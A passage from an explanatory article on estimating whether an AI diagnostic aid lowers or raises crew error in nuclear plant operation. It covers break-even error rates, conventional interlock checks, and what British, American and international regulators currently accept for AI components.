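The comparison also depends on how often crews recover from their mistakes. Suppose crews fail to correct 10% of their ordinary mistakes but 20% of those that follow wrong advice, because the aid keeps displaying the same diagnosis. The break-even error rate for uncorrected mistakes then falls to 2.5%.

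Managers should make the comparison separately for each plant condition. With the original values, an aid that is wrong 1% of the time reduces the crew's overall error probability from 0.02 to 0.008. But if the aid is wrong in 10% of slow leaks, and the crew's error probabilities are the same there, it raises the probability in those leaks from 0.02 to 0.035.

The crew's probabilities would probably differ in slow leaks, which are harder to diagnose without help. If they were 0.1 with no aid, 0.02 with right advice and 0.5 with wrong advice, the break-even rate would be 17%, and an aid that was wrong 10% of the time would still help. Researchers therefore need to test crews without the aid in the unusual conditions too. If the aid proved harmful in those conditions, the plant could tell crews not to use it then, provided the crews could recognize the conditions.

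### What regulators currently accept

In their 2024 paper, the American, Canadian and British regulators said that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also thought testing alone could not provide significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. Adelard similarly concluded in March 2026 that developers cannot yet show that AI components are as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be. An analyst can still calculate a value for the third term, but regulators are unlikely to accept it as the main argument for safety.

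Regulators instead emphasize limiting what happens when the AI is wrong. Adelard gives three ways to justify an AI component: the plant can tolerate its failures, other equipment or people can prevent the harm, or the AI can reduce other risks by more than the risk it adds. The break-even calculation addresses only the third. British law also requires operators to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, so an aid that barely breaks even would probably not be acceptable if a second level gauge on the main panel could provide the same benefit.

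A conventional check can make the plant less dependent on the aid's error rate. For example, simple software could block any recommendation to stop injection unless two separate gauges showed enough water. If it stopped nine out of ten wrong recommendations, the frequency in the first example would fall from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in a million per year. Engineers could estimate the reliability of this check with established methods, but they would have to make sure it did not rely on the same faulty sensor as the aid.

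ONR's more recent *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is encouraging about AI but gives no method for estimating error rates. It describes a project in which regulators and companies examined two uses of machine learning to analyze images and found no fundamental conflict with British regulation. ONR notes that nuclear sites have put few AI systems into operation, especially for safety-related functions, and that there is no recognized consensus on how to assure them. It suggests that plants may need extra protection during early operation, until they understand the risks better. The report is not a formal regulatory position.

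*International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, summarizes discussions about using AI to look for anomalies in live plant data. The participants concluded that explaining the AI's output is not enough for applications with high safety implications. They called for representative data and for standards for verifying and validating AI.

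In October 2024, the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the existing rules generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need more guidance. Nuclear Engineering International lists safety-related software and human factors among the gaps. An American plant could therefore propose a diagnostic aid under the present rules, but it would have to work out for itself how to estimate the aid's errors and their effect on the crew.
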